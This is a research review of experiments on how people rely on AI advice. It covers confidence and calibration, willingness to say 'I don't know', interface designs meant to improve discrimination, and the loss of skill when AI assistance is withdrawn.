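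How far these results apply to everyday use depends largely on how often users are right without help. Many people ask an assistant about things they know nothing about, and the experiment is a fair model of those questions. But they also ask about their own work. A user who is right 80 percent of the time on two-option questions would agree with an always-wrong assistant on only 20 percent of them, and would quickly become suspicious. Users can also get feedback that the experiment withheld, such as an obviously impossible total from a faulty spreadsheet formula.

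Knowledgeable users would therefore catch a hopeless assistant much sooner than these students did, but a commercial assistant is unlikely to be that bad. Even this user would need about 310 questions to tell from agreement alone whether an assistant is right 98 or 90 percent of the time, but only about 35 with outcome feedback.

The experiments also differ from normal use because the researchers instructed the models to defend falsehoods as persuasively as they could, while most errors by real assistants are accidental. An assistant defending an accidental error might argue more consistently or less inventively. The models abandoned the answer in 8 percent of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, though GPT-5 never did. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, so people with more at stake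 might well have argued back harder.

### When the AI gets worse

An assistant can also change after people have formed a view of it. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify 216 images on their own, then again in a later session with advice from a supposed AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others told real photographs from AI-generated pictures. The advice was right about 90 percent of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then dropped to about 75, 60 and 45 percent in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90 percent for the last 72.

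Participants were somewhat selective in following the advice. According to the published counts, they classified about 66 percent of the images correctly alone and 79 percent with advice, while the advice was right 80 percent of the time. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, they switched to it 74 percent of the time if it was right and 35 percent if it was wrong. Part of that difference must come from looking at the image a second time, because people sometimes correct themselves without help.

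Peters and Scharlau measured performance in each phase by d′, a statistic for how well someone distinguishes two categories. It was about 2.0 in the first phase, 1.3 to 1.4 while the advice was bad, and 2.0 again afterwards. For a person with no bias toward either category, these values correspond to about 84, 75 and 84 percent correct. People would have done better by copying the AI during the good phases, but they did much better than the AI during the bad phase, when it was right only 60 percent of the time on average.

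The participants also rated their trust and distrust five times. The ratings had not clearly changed after the first block of worse advice, which was 75 percent accurate. By the end of the bad phase, trust had fallen and distrust had risen, and neither had recovered by the end of the session. Yet participants went back to using the advice about as much as before, judging by both their own reports and their performance. Researchers who asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that the bad phase had made participants rely on the AI less.

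Trust probably fell after the AI got worse, but the paper is inconsistent about this. Its abstract reports that trust rose, and the signs of the coefficients in its results would normally indicate a rise. But its results section, discussion and conclusion all describe a fall, as do Paderborn University's press release, *AI study shows*, and the first author's dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2025), which discusses the experiments at length. The abstract therefore probably contains a mistake.

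People missed the first drop in accuracy, which is not surprising. The paper mentions feedback on correct answers only for the practice rounds, so participants mostly had to rely on their own judgment. Someone who is right 66 percent of the time would agree with the AI on about 15 of 24 images when the AI is 90 percent accurate, about 14 when it is 75 percent accurate, and about 12 when it is 45 percent accurate. If a company's update made an assistant that much worse, a user without feedback could easily take a long time to notice.

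Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning helps. They told everyone that the AI performed well but could make errors. They then told one group to use its classifications, and the other to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The cautioned group accepted 44 percent of the wrong advice and 85 percent of the right advice, compared with 46 and 86 percent in the other group. Advice improved the cautioned group's d′ by 0.85 and the other group's by 0.89.

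The warning thus brought no overall benefit and may have done slight harm. People gained a little less from right advice, and any reduction in the damage from wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of the four versions of the experiment showed the benefit the researchers expected. Other warnings may work better, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that one reduced the errors people picked up from a biased AI. But the students who talked to a chatbot had also read that it might be wrong and that they should think critically, and without feedback almost nine in ten still took its answer on the question they were unsure about.

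## Experiments on how confident people are after AI advice

A wrong answer from an AI assistant does more lasting harm if the user feels sure of it, because people seldom check what they feel sure of. Suppose that checking an answer takes five minutes and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking saves time on average when the answer has more than about an 8 percent chance of being wrong. A user who is 95 percent sure will therefore skip the check. But if only 75 percent of the answers they feel this sure of are right, each check would have saved a net ten minutes on average.

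Recent experiments suggest that access to AI usually makes people more confident in their answers, even when the AI is wrong. Over months, a user who rarely checks an assistant's answers also learns little about its accuracy or their own. For example, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that students who practised with unrestricted AI later did worse in an exam without it and did not recognise this.

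### An assistant that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

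Participants with access to AI could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o on any question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one, with a short justification, the other half. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without AI got 45.8 percent of the questions right. People with AI got 71.0 percent right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong one.

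These figures understate the effect of consulting the AI, because participants opened the chat on only just over half of the questions. If the chat affected accuracy only when participants opened it, consulting the AI raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 27 points when the AI was wrong.

Participants who opened the chat gave the AI's answer 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. The second figure overstates the AI's influence because people often give the tempting wrong answer without help. The 27-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of that influence.

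After the seven questions, participants rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 without AI and 77.0 with it. If these ratings are read as percentages, they show how confidence can rise faster than accuracy:

- Without AI, people were 65.3 percent confident and 45.8 percent correct, a calibration gap of 19.5 points.
- With AI, they were 77.0 percent confident and about 51.3 percent correct (the average of 71.0 and 31.5), a gap of 25.7 points.

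Access to AI therefore raised accuracy by 5.5 points and confidence by 11.7, which widened the gap by about 6 points.

A more accurate assistant would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidence fell by only about 1 point for each extra question the AI got wrong, and even that drop could be due to chance. If confidence had stayed at 77 and people had used the AI in the same way, an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time would have raised accuracy to about 67 percent and cut the gap to 10 points. By this estimate, people are better calibrated with AI than without it once the AI is right about two thirds of the time.

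The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. This lowered accuracy both with and without AI, but participants who often used the AI still answered far more questions correctly when it was right (71.3 percent) than when it was wrong (12.1 percent).

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone also answered one question without AI.

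| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people much more likely to reject the AI's wrong answers. But they also made people better at the problems in general, so the gap in accuracy between working alone and working with a wrong AI didn't shrink. It was 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them, a difference that could be chance. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

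Participants in this experiment rated their confidence after every question, averaging 82.2 with access to AI and 77.5 without it. Their confidence was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and payment and feedback did not clearly change it. Still, a rating 10 points higher was associated with 22 percent higher odds of being right.

### The theory of a third system

Shaw and Nave interpret these results using their Tri-System Theory. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2), and the theory adds AI as System 3. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep reasoning themselves, as they do with a calculator.

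The experiments support the behavioural finding much better than the theory. Shaw and Nave pooled the cases in which people consulted the AI and it was wrong. They counted giving the AI's answer as surrender (73.2 percent of cases) and rejecting it for the right answer as offloading (19.7 percent). But the answer alone doesn't show how someone reached it. A participant who worked through the problem, made the usual mistake and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as having surrendered.

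In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender don't recognise that the AI has made the decision. The experiments recorded only answers, chat use and confidence, so they can't show whether participants knew that they were giving the AI's answer.

Ordinary advice-taking could explain the same results. People give more weight to an advisor they believe is accurate, and participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback can distinguish surrender from deference, because seeing the AI's errors should weaken deference. Payment and feedback reduced the rate at which participants followed wrong answers from 80 to 58 percent. The remaining cases might be surrender, or participants might have needed more than a handful of questions to learn how often the AI erred.

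### Giving up "I don't know"

A confident person is also less likely to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that online text seldom mentions. The language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could decline to answer any question.

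In the first experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a close repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

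| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| AI on request | Yes | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| AI on request, with reminders of the payment | No | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| AI on request, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
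| AI advice shown automatically | No | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| AI advice shown automatically | Yes | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it. Payment made people consult the AI slightly less (for example, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in the first of these three experiments) and made people with AI more accurate. But it restored few of the "I don't know" responses, even when a wrong answer cost money. The rates in the second row imply that paid participants lost an average of about 8 cents over six questions without AI and 38 cents with it.

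Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the first of these three experiments. Unpaid participants without AI were well calibrated on average. They got 28 percent of answers correct, and their confidence was 29.6. Unpaid participants with AI got only 10 percent correct, but their confidence was 75.9, a gap of about 66 points. Payment reduced the gap with AI to about 57 points, mostly by making people more accurate.

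### Trusting a tool that usually works

Participants in these experiments may have been behaving sensibly. The researchers hid the AI's unreliability, and people who have mostly had good answers from chatbots have reason to trust one. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure of an answer but disagrees with an AI they believe is right 95 percent of the time. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the AI will be right in about 80 percent of such disagreements, so switching to its answer is reasonable, and so is a confidence of 77. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be rational, and Wharton Executive Education makes the same point about well-defined tasks in which AI is more accurate than people.

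Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and whether their trust was reasonable depends on what they knew. People with a reliable source should say "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the AI is usually right. Three stronger models often answered the film questions correctly, but all failed on the hardest.

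Still, reasonable trust doesn't explain everything. In the last two experiments, payment improved accuracy with AI but not without it, although the advice was the same, so unpaid participants probably had some knowledge they didn't use. The tempting answers on the reflection test are also easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not $1.10. Skipping that sum is a reasonable way to save effort when nothing is at stake, but the same habit could lead to an expensive mistake on a tax return.

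### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

Someone who feels surer after AI advice may have gained confidence in the AI, in themselves or in both. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured the two separately. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and rated both kinds of confidence on a seven-point scale before and after planning each one.

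In the first experiment, 200 people could request a plan written by GPT-4, and did so for 81 percent of events. Those who requested advice gained more confidence in the AI, while those who declined it gained more in themselves. But people chose whether to ask, so these differences may reflect existing differences between the two groups rather than an effect of the advice.

The second experiment therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or no advice on the middle two events. Advice raised confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it raised self-confidence too, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, advice made no difference to people who started with average self-confidence (p = 0.999), while it raised self-confidence in those who started with little and lowered it in those who started with a lot. People who copied more of the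 AI's text did end up more confident in themselves, but they chose how much to copy, so the copying may not have caused the difference.

Advice also had no detectable effect on how confident people felt before the last event, which everyone planned alone. Two rounds of advice may have been too few to change their confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), by contrast, reports that people's self-confidence moved toward the confidence an AI displayed and stayed there after the AI was gone.

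The researchers had secretly deleted three important steps from each of the AI's plans. People who received these plans wrote more complete plans of their own, covering 55.5 percent of the points in a model answer, compared with 43.5 percent for people working alone. But they included only 17.9 percent of the deleted steps, compared with 24.7 percent for people working alone. A user who judged the AI's plan by its overall detail could easily have missed what it left out.

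A chatbot's explanations may raise confidence more than its answers do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent but didn't raise confidence. Confidence rose slightly after the explanation, with no further gain in accuracy. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the result is suggestive at best.

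### Whether people overestimate their work with AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average, participants thought they had got 16.5 right, but they actually got 13.0. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* calls this overestimation concerning.

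The second experiment gives less reason to blame AI for the overestimation. It had 452 participants, including a group without AI, and everyone could earn a bonus by estimating their own score accurately. People with AI estimated 17.1 and scored 13.3, while people without it estimated 13.6 and scored 9.7. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly 4 questions, so AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount.

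This seems to conflict with the wider gaps in the other experiments, but the AI systems differed greatly in accuracy. The table shows the scores as percentages and, for Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, uses the unpaid participants' results.

| Experiment | How often the AI was right | Confidence with AI | Accuracy with AI | Gap with AI | Gap without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost never | 76 | 10 | 66 | 2 |
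| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About 50% | 77 | 51 | 26 | 20 |
| Fernandes and colleagues, second experiment | About 68% | 86 | 67 | 19 | 20 |

Accuracy with AI varied by 57 points across these experiments, but confidence varied by only 10. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks and measured confidence in different ways, but it suggests that people feel fairly sure when they work with AI, and that whether they are overconfident depends largely on the AI's accuracy. Average overconfidence should therefore shrink as assistants improve, unless people's confidence rises just as fast.

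A smaller average gap would not make individual errors easier to find. Fernandes and colleagues also measured how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, a typical participant with AI would have been more confident in the right one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without AI and 50 percent by guessing. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, so understanding the technology may not help much.

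Participants' overestimates may have come largely from overrating the AI. In the first experiment, they thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17 or 18 questions right, but it averaged 13.7 when the researchers tested it.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) warns of a different mistake, in which people misjudge their own competence. AI can make a novice's work look like an expert's, which removes one of the cues people use to judge their own skill. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment showed no sign of this mistake. Before they started, they expected to get an average of 11.6 of the 20 questions right without AI, and their average estimate was the same afterwards. However, the session lasted only about 42 minutes, and the question explicitly asked them to imagine working without AI. People who spend months handing in AI-assisted reports and being praised for them may find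 it harder to distinguish their own ability from the assistant's.

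## Tests of ways to improve reliance while the AI is in use

Designers of an AI assistant can change when users see its answer, what appears beside it and how quickly users can accept it. Researchers have tested all three, usually hoping to stop people from accepting wrong advice. Several of these designs succeed, but some do so only by making people follow all advice less, including correct advice.

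### Discrimination and overall reliance

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 60 and the person on the other 40. The table gives invented results for ordinary advice and for three changes to its design. The last column adds the rate of following right advice to the rate of rejecting wrong advice. The sum is about 100 percent for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong.

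| | Followed right advice (of 60) | Followed wrong advice (of 40) | Correct final answers (of 100) | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 36 | 16 | 60 | 120% |
| Design that lowers reliance | 24 | 8 | 56 | 120% |
| Design that raises reliance | 48 | 24 | 64 | 120% |
| Design that improves discrimination | 42 | 10 | 72 | 145% |

The design that lowers reliance halves the number of wrong answers the person accepts, but it also makes the person less accurate. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would still call it a success. With the design that improves discrimination, the person follows the AI 52 times, as often as with ordinary advice, but is better at choosing when to follow it.

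Real users often need to rely on AI more. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people followed correct advice that contradicted them 34 percent of the time and rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time. They disagreed with the AI in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. By these figures, people ended up right in about 18 of the 34, so they would have done better by always deferring. People who were less accurate on their own had more reason to defer but were not systematically more willing to.

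### Answering before seeing the advice

Advice research gives a good reason to make people answer before they see the AI's answer, since this keeps their answer independent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their conclusion, main evidence and confidence before the AI's panel appears. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first answer.

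Having people answer before they see the advice also risks entrenching them in their first answer, because it can bring back egocentric discounting, as it did in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie experiments. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes studies in which experts who answered first used an AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) found a similar effect without asking for a written first answer. Participants watched clips from a British game show in which two contestants each promise to split a prize and then secretly choose whether to split or steal it. An algorithm flagged four of the 20 clips as showing someone very likely or very unlikely to steal, and three of the four flags were right. The 202 people who saw each flag before its clip changed their predictions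 considerably and became more accurate. The 191 who saw it after the clip, having already formed a view, changed their predictions much less and did not become significantly more accurate. The two groups thought the algorithm was equally accurate, but those who saw the flags late had more confidence in their own ability.

Early advice helped in that experiment, probably because the flags were usually right and people are poor at spotting liars. But early advice can also make people stick with a wrong answer from the AI. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on diagnosis from medical images, found a higher risk of this when participants saw the AI's answer immediately than when they made a provisional diagnosis first.

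*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found instead that answering before seeing an AI's prediction raised the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 58 percent. The researchers asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the students. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest answered first. Answering first may also have raised agreement overall, though that smaller effect could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Participants who answered first also took longer, at 16.4 minutes on average compared with 13.8.

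Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a first answer were more open to the AI's answer. But their measure also counts wrong AI predictions that matched the participant's own first answer, so some participants may have made the mistake themselves and then seen the AI confirm it. The result also rests on only four wrong predictions, the same for every participant, so different students might have produced a different result.

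*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these shared mistakes can matter. In its experiment, 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared beside the photographs. In another, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

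Participants used these contradictions well. The published percentages imply that they switched about 59 percent of the time when the AI was right and 16 percent when it was wrong. But on about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants had already made the same mistake, so they saw no contradiction and had no chance to reconsider. Across all the pairs that the AI got wrong, their final answers matched the AI's about 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the advice appeared immediately. On the pairs that it got right, their answers matched slightly more often with delayed advice (96 percent compared with 94). The paper concludes that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance, but in this experiment it did so only in the cases where participants saw the advice. Overall accuracy was 93.2 percent with delayed advice and about 92.3 percent with immediate advice,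 a difference that could be due to chance.

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (Cooper, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice on detecting deepfakes, which are fake media made with AI. The advice improved detection equally for participants who received it while they were deciding and for those who received it only after an initial judgment. Participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed with their expectations of its ability.

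Answering before seeing the AI's advice has made people follow AI less in some experiments and more in others, and none of these results shows that it reliably improves their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It may still be worth doing because people who record their first answers can later compare the AI's accuracy with their own. These experiments were too short to test that benefit.

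### Showing the AI's confidence

Users could better tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones if it showed which answers were doubtful. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people and 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working without the AI got about 26 percent right.

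The AI's confidence label was accurate on eight puzzles, showing high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. It was reversed on seven puzzles and showed medium confidence on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with accurate labels, but by only 2 on those with reversed labels.

People were more willing to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the label showed high confidence. Low-confidence labels did even more harm by leading people to reject right advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured this with an index that compares how often people with a wrong first answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it, where a value above 1 means rejection was more common. The index was 0.53 when the label showed high confidence and 5.96 when it showed low confidence.

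So good labels improve discrimination, but mostly because people follow the AI's judgement of when its advice is reliable. The label was right for only eight of the 15 puzzles labelled high or low, so participants would have lost little by ignoring it. They didn't know this, and their ratings suggest that few noticed. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice as clearly more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87), but rated advice with good labels only slightly above advice with reversed ones (2.21 compared with 2.09).

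Every participant saw labels on every puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show that good labels are better than none. The good and reversed labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. A real AI is more likely to be overconfident in general than to have its confidence exactly reversed.

Even with a perfectly calibrated confidence label, a user deciding whether to follow an AI's answer also needs to know how likely they are to be right on their own. An answer that is 70 percent likely to be right is worth following if the user is guessing, but usually not if the user is right 90 percent of the time. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on each case and tested three ways of using those estimates, one of which was to display them. Taken together, these methods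 improved decisions and reduced undue trust in the AI without making people distrust it when it was right, so people became better at telling when to trust it, not just more cautious. However, this approach requires a system that can predict the user's accuracy, which is much harder in an open-ended conversation than in a fixed task.

### Explanations that adapt to the user's trust

Explanations have a poor record of helping people judge advice. Berger and colleagues examined 16 experimental conditions with explained advice and found no clear overall improvement in discrimination. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

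In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether explanations work better when they counter the user's current attitude to the AI. Reasons supporting a good answer could make a distrustful user consider it instead of dismissing it, and someone who trusts the AI too much may need reasons why it could be wrong. Members of the public answered 30 science questions, and doctors worked through 30 diagnosis problems. On each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

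These trust ratings predicted whether people accepted the AI's next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

The adaptive system gave a supporting explanation when trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 percent, depending on the task and whether the AI was overconfident. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent. In both cases, the opposite error did not rise by as much, and final decisions became more accurate.

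The researchers then repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. The table covers only disagreements that occurred when trust was below 5 or above 8.

| | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of right advice followed and wrong advice rejected | 117% | 132% |
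| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is some of the best evidence that a design can improve discrimination. Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, and constant counter-explanations made people with high trust do worse when the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people exposed to many misleading explanations stop trusting them.

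The size of the effect is uncertain because the main comparisons use only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations can themselves change who reaches those moments and when. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust. The researchers' best estimate of trust from the record of answers correlated only about 0.5 with people's ratings. A commercial assistant could ask for a rating after every answer, but users would probably soon stop giving honest ones.

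### Forced reflection

Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine interrupt people before they act on a first impression. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea, which they call cognitive forcing, to AI advice. Their designs included making people wait for the AI's answer, showing it only on request and asking for the person's own answer first. According to Spillner and colleagues, having people answer first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and also lowered their trust in the AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective of the original designs frustrating or cumbersome.

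Later tests have given mixed results. In another of Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiments, 80 people could see the AI's answer only by pressing a key, which they did on 26.5 percent of pairs. They tended to follow the advice when they asked for it, presumably because they were undecided. Compared with when the answer appeared automatically, they were slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though the latter difference could be chance. Overall accuracy did not change, so this design mostly lowered reliance.

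A similar experiment with 77 people always showed the AI's answer and let people request a score for how similar the two faces were. People requested the score on 12.6 percent of pairs and were less likely to accept the AI's answer when they did, even if the answer was right. Kokje and colleagues think that people requested the score when they were already sceptical. The score did not make them more accurate.

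A pause seems to work better when it comes after the advice and is used only when trust is high. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. This reduced the combined rate of over-reliance and under-reliance and made decisions more accurate, so it improved discrimination. But a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking, shown before its answer to people with low trust, did not help. A delay may help by giving people time to examine a specific answer. The researchers tested these pauses only on science questions with an AI whose confidence was well calibrated.

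Making people reflect also does not guarantee that they will reason well. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. These people may be the most likely to accept an AI's answer without checking it. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a more demanding design, in which people reviewed the intermediate steps of the AI's work as well as its conclusion. The design's success depended on whether people made good decisions at those steps.

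### Caution when the AI is very accurate

A pause or a counter-explanation can improve discrimination and still make people less accurate if the AI is much better than they are. Suppose that a person answers 70 percent of two-choice questions correctly, and that when the AI contradicts them, a pause makes them reject an extra 20 percent of its wrong advice and an extra 5 percent of its right advice. The rate of rejecting wrong advice plus the rate of accepting right advice then rises by 15 points. The table shows the results over 1,000 questions if the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

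| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Disagreements in which the AI is wrong | Right answers gained | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 225 | 175 | 35 | 11 |
| 95% | 285 | 35 | 7 | 14 |

The pause adds about 24 correct answers overall with the less accurate AI but loses about 7 with the more accurate one, because the person then has far fewer wrong answers to catch and slightly more correct ones to reject by mistake. The AI was right between half and three quarters of the time in Fregosi's, Spillner's and most of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, so the same designs would probably help users of a very accurate assistant less than those results suggest.

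Designers could avoid most of this delay by asking users for a first answer only when confidence is low, as Spillner and colleagues suggest. However, this would not protect users from errors the AI makes with high confidence.

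## Experiments that take the AI away

Pauses, confidence labels and explanations can improve the answers people give while using an AI, but those answers don't show whether people could still do the work alone. Withdrawal tests measure that directly by testing people after they lose access to the AI, though the meaning of the scores depends on what they are compared with.

Suppose a trainee who gets 60 percent of problems right practises with an AI for an hour. The trainee gets 90 percent right during that hour and 65 percent right alone afterwards. A second trainee of the same ability practises for an hour without AI and then gets 75 percent right. The first trainee's 25-point drop when the AI is removed shows only how much the AI was contributing. The first trainee still improved by 5 points, but using the AI made that improvement 10 points smaller than it would have been with solo practice.

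*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes rules for such tests. It recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the same kind of task without AI and one that does no extra practice, because people who practise with AI may learn more than those who don't practise but less than those who practise alone. It also recommends unfamiliar test questions and a delay before the test, since a passing change can look like a lasting one in an immediate test. Few experiments so far meet all these conditions.

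People may score low without the AI for three reasons. They may never have learned the skill, because the AI did the work that would have taught it. They may have lost the skill through disuse. Or they may still have it but not make the effort. A test has to separate these causes to show what would help, since someone who never learned the skill needs teaching, while someone who has stopped trying may only need a reason to try.

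### Skills that people never learn

In autumn 2023, researchers tested two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 students in maths classes at a high school in Turkey (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). Each of the four 90-minute sessions began with a lesson, continued with practice problems and ended with an exam that students took without laptops or notes (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). During practice, one group used only textbooks and class notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but followed instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints instead of answers.

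During practice, students with GPT Base got marks 48 percent higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor got marks 127 percent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group's marks were 17 percent lower than the textbook group's, while the GPT Tutor group's were about the same. These percentages are relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

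Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades, so students had a reason to try. It is therefore more likely that they missed out on learning than that they held back effort. Dolan adds that most students with GPT Base just asked it for the answer.

The two tutors differed in accuracy as well as in their willingness to give answers. GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time, while GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions. Some students may have done badly in the exam because they had copied faulty methods, and today's more accurate models would do less of this harm. But a more accurate chatbot also gives students less reason to work anything out themselves. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, and it measured learning only on the same day.

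Practice marks can be a poor measure of learning. Students with GPT Tutor got more than twice the practice marks of classmates with textbooks but did no better in the exam.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had learned with AI averaged about 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who had learned without it.

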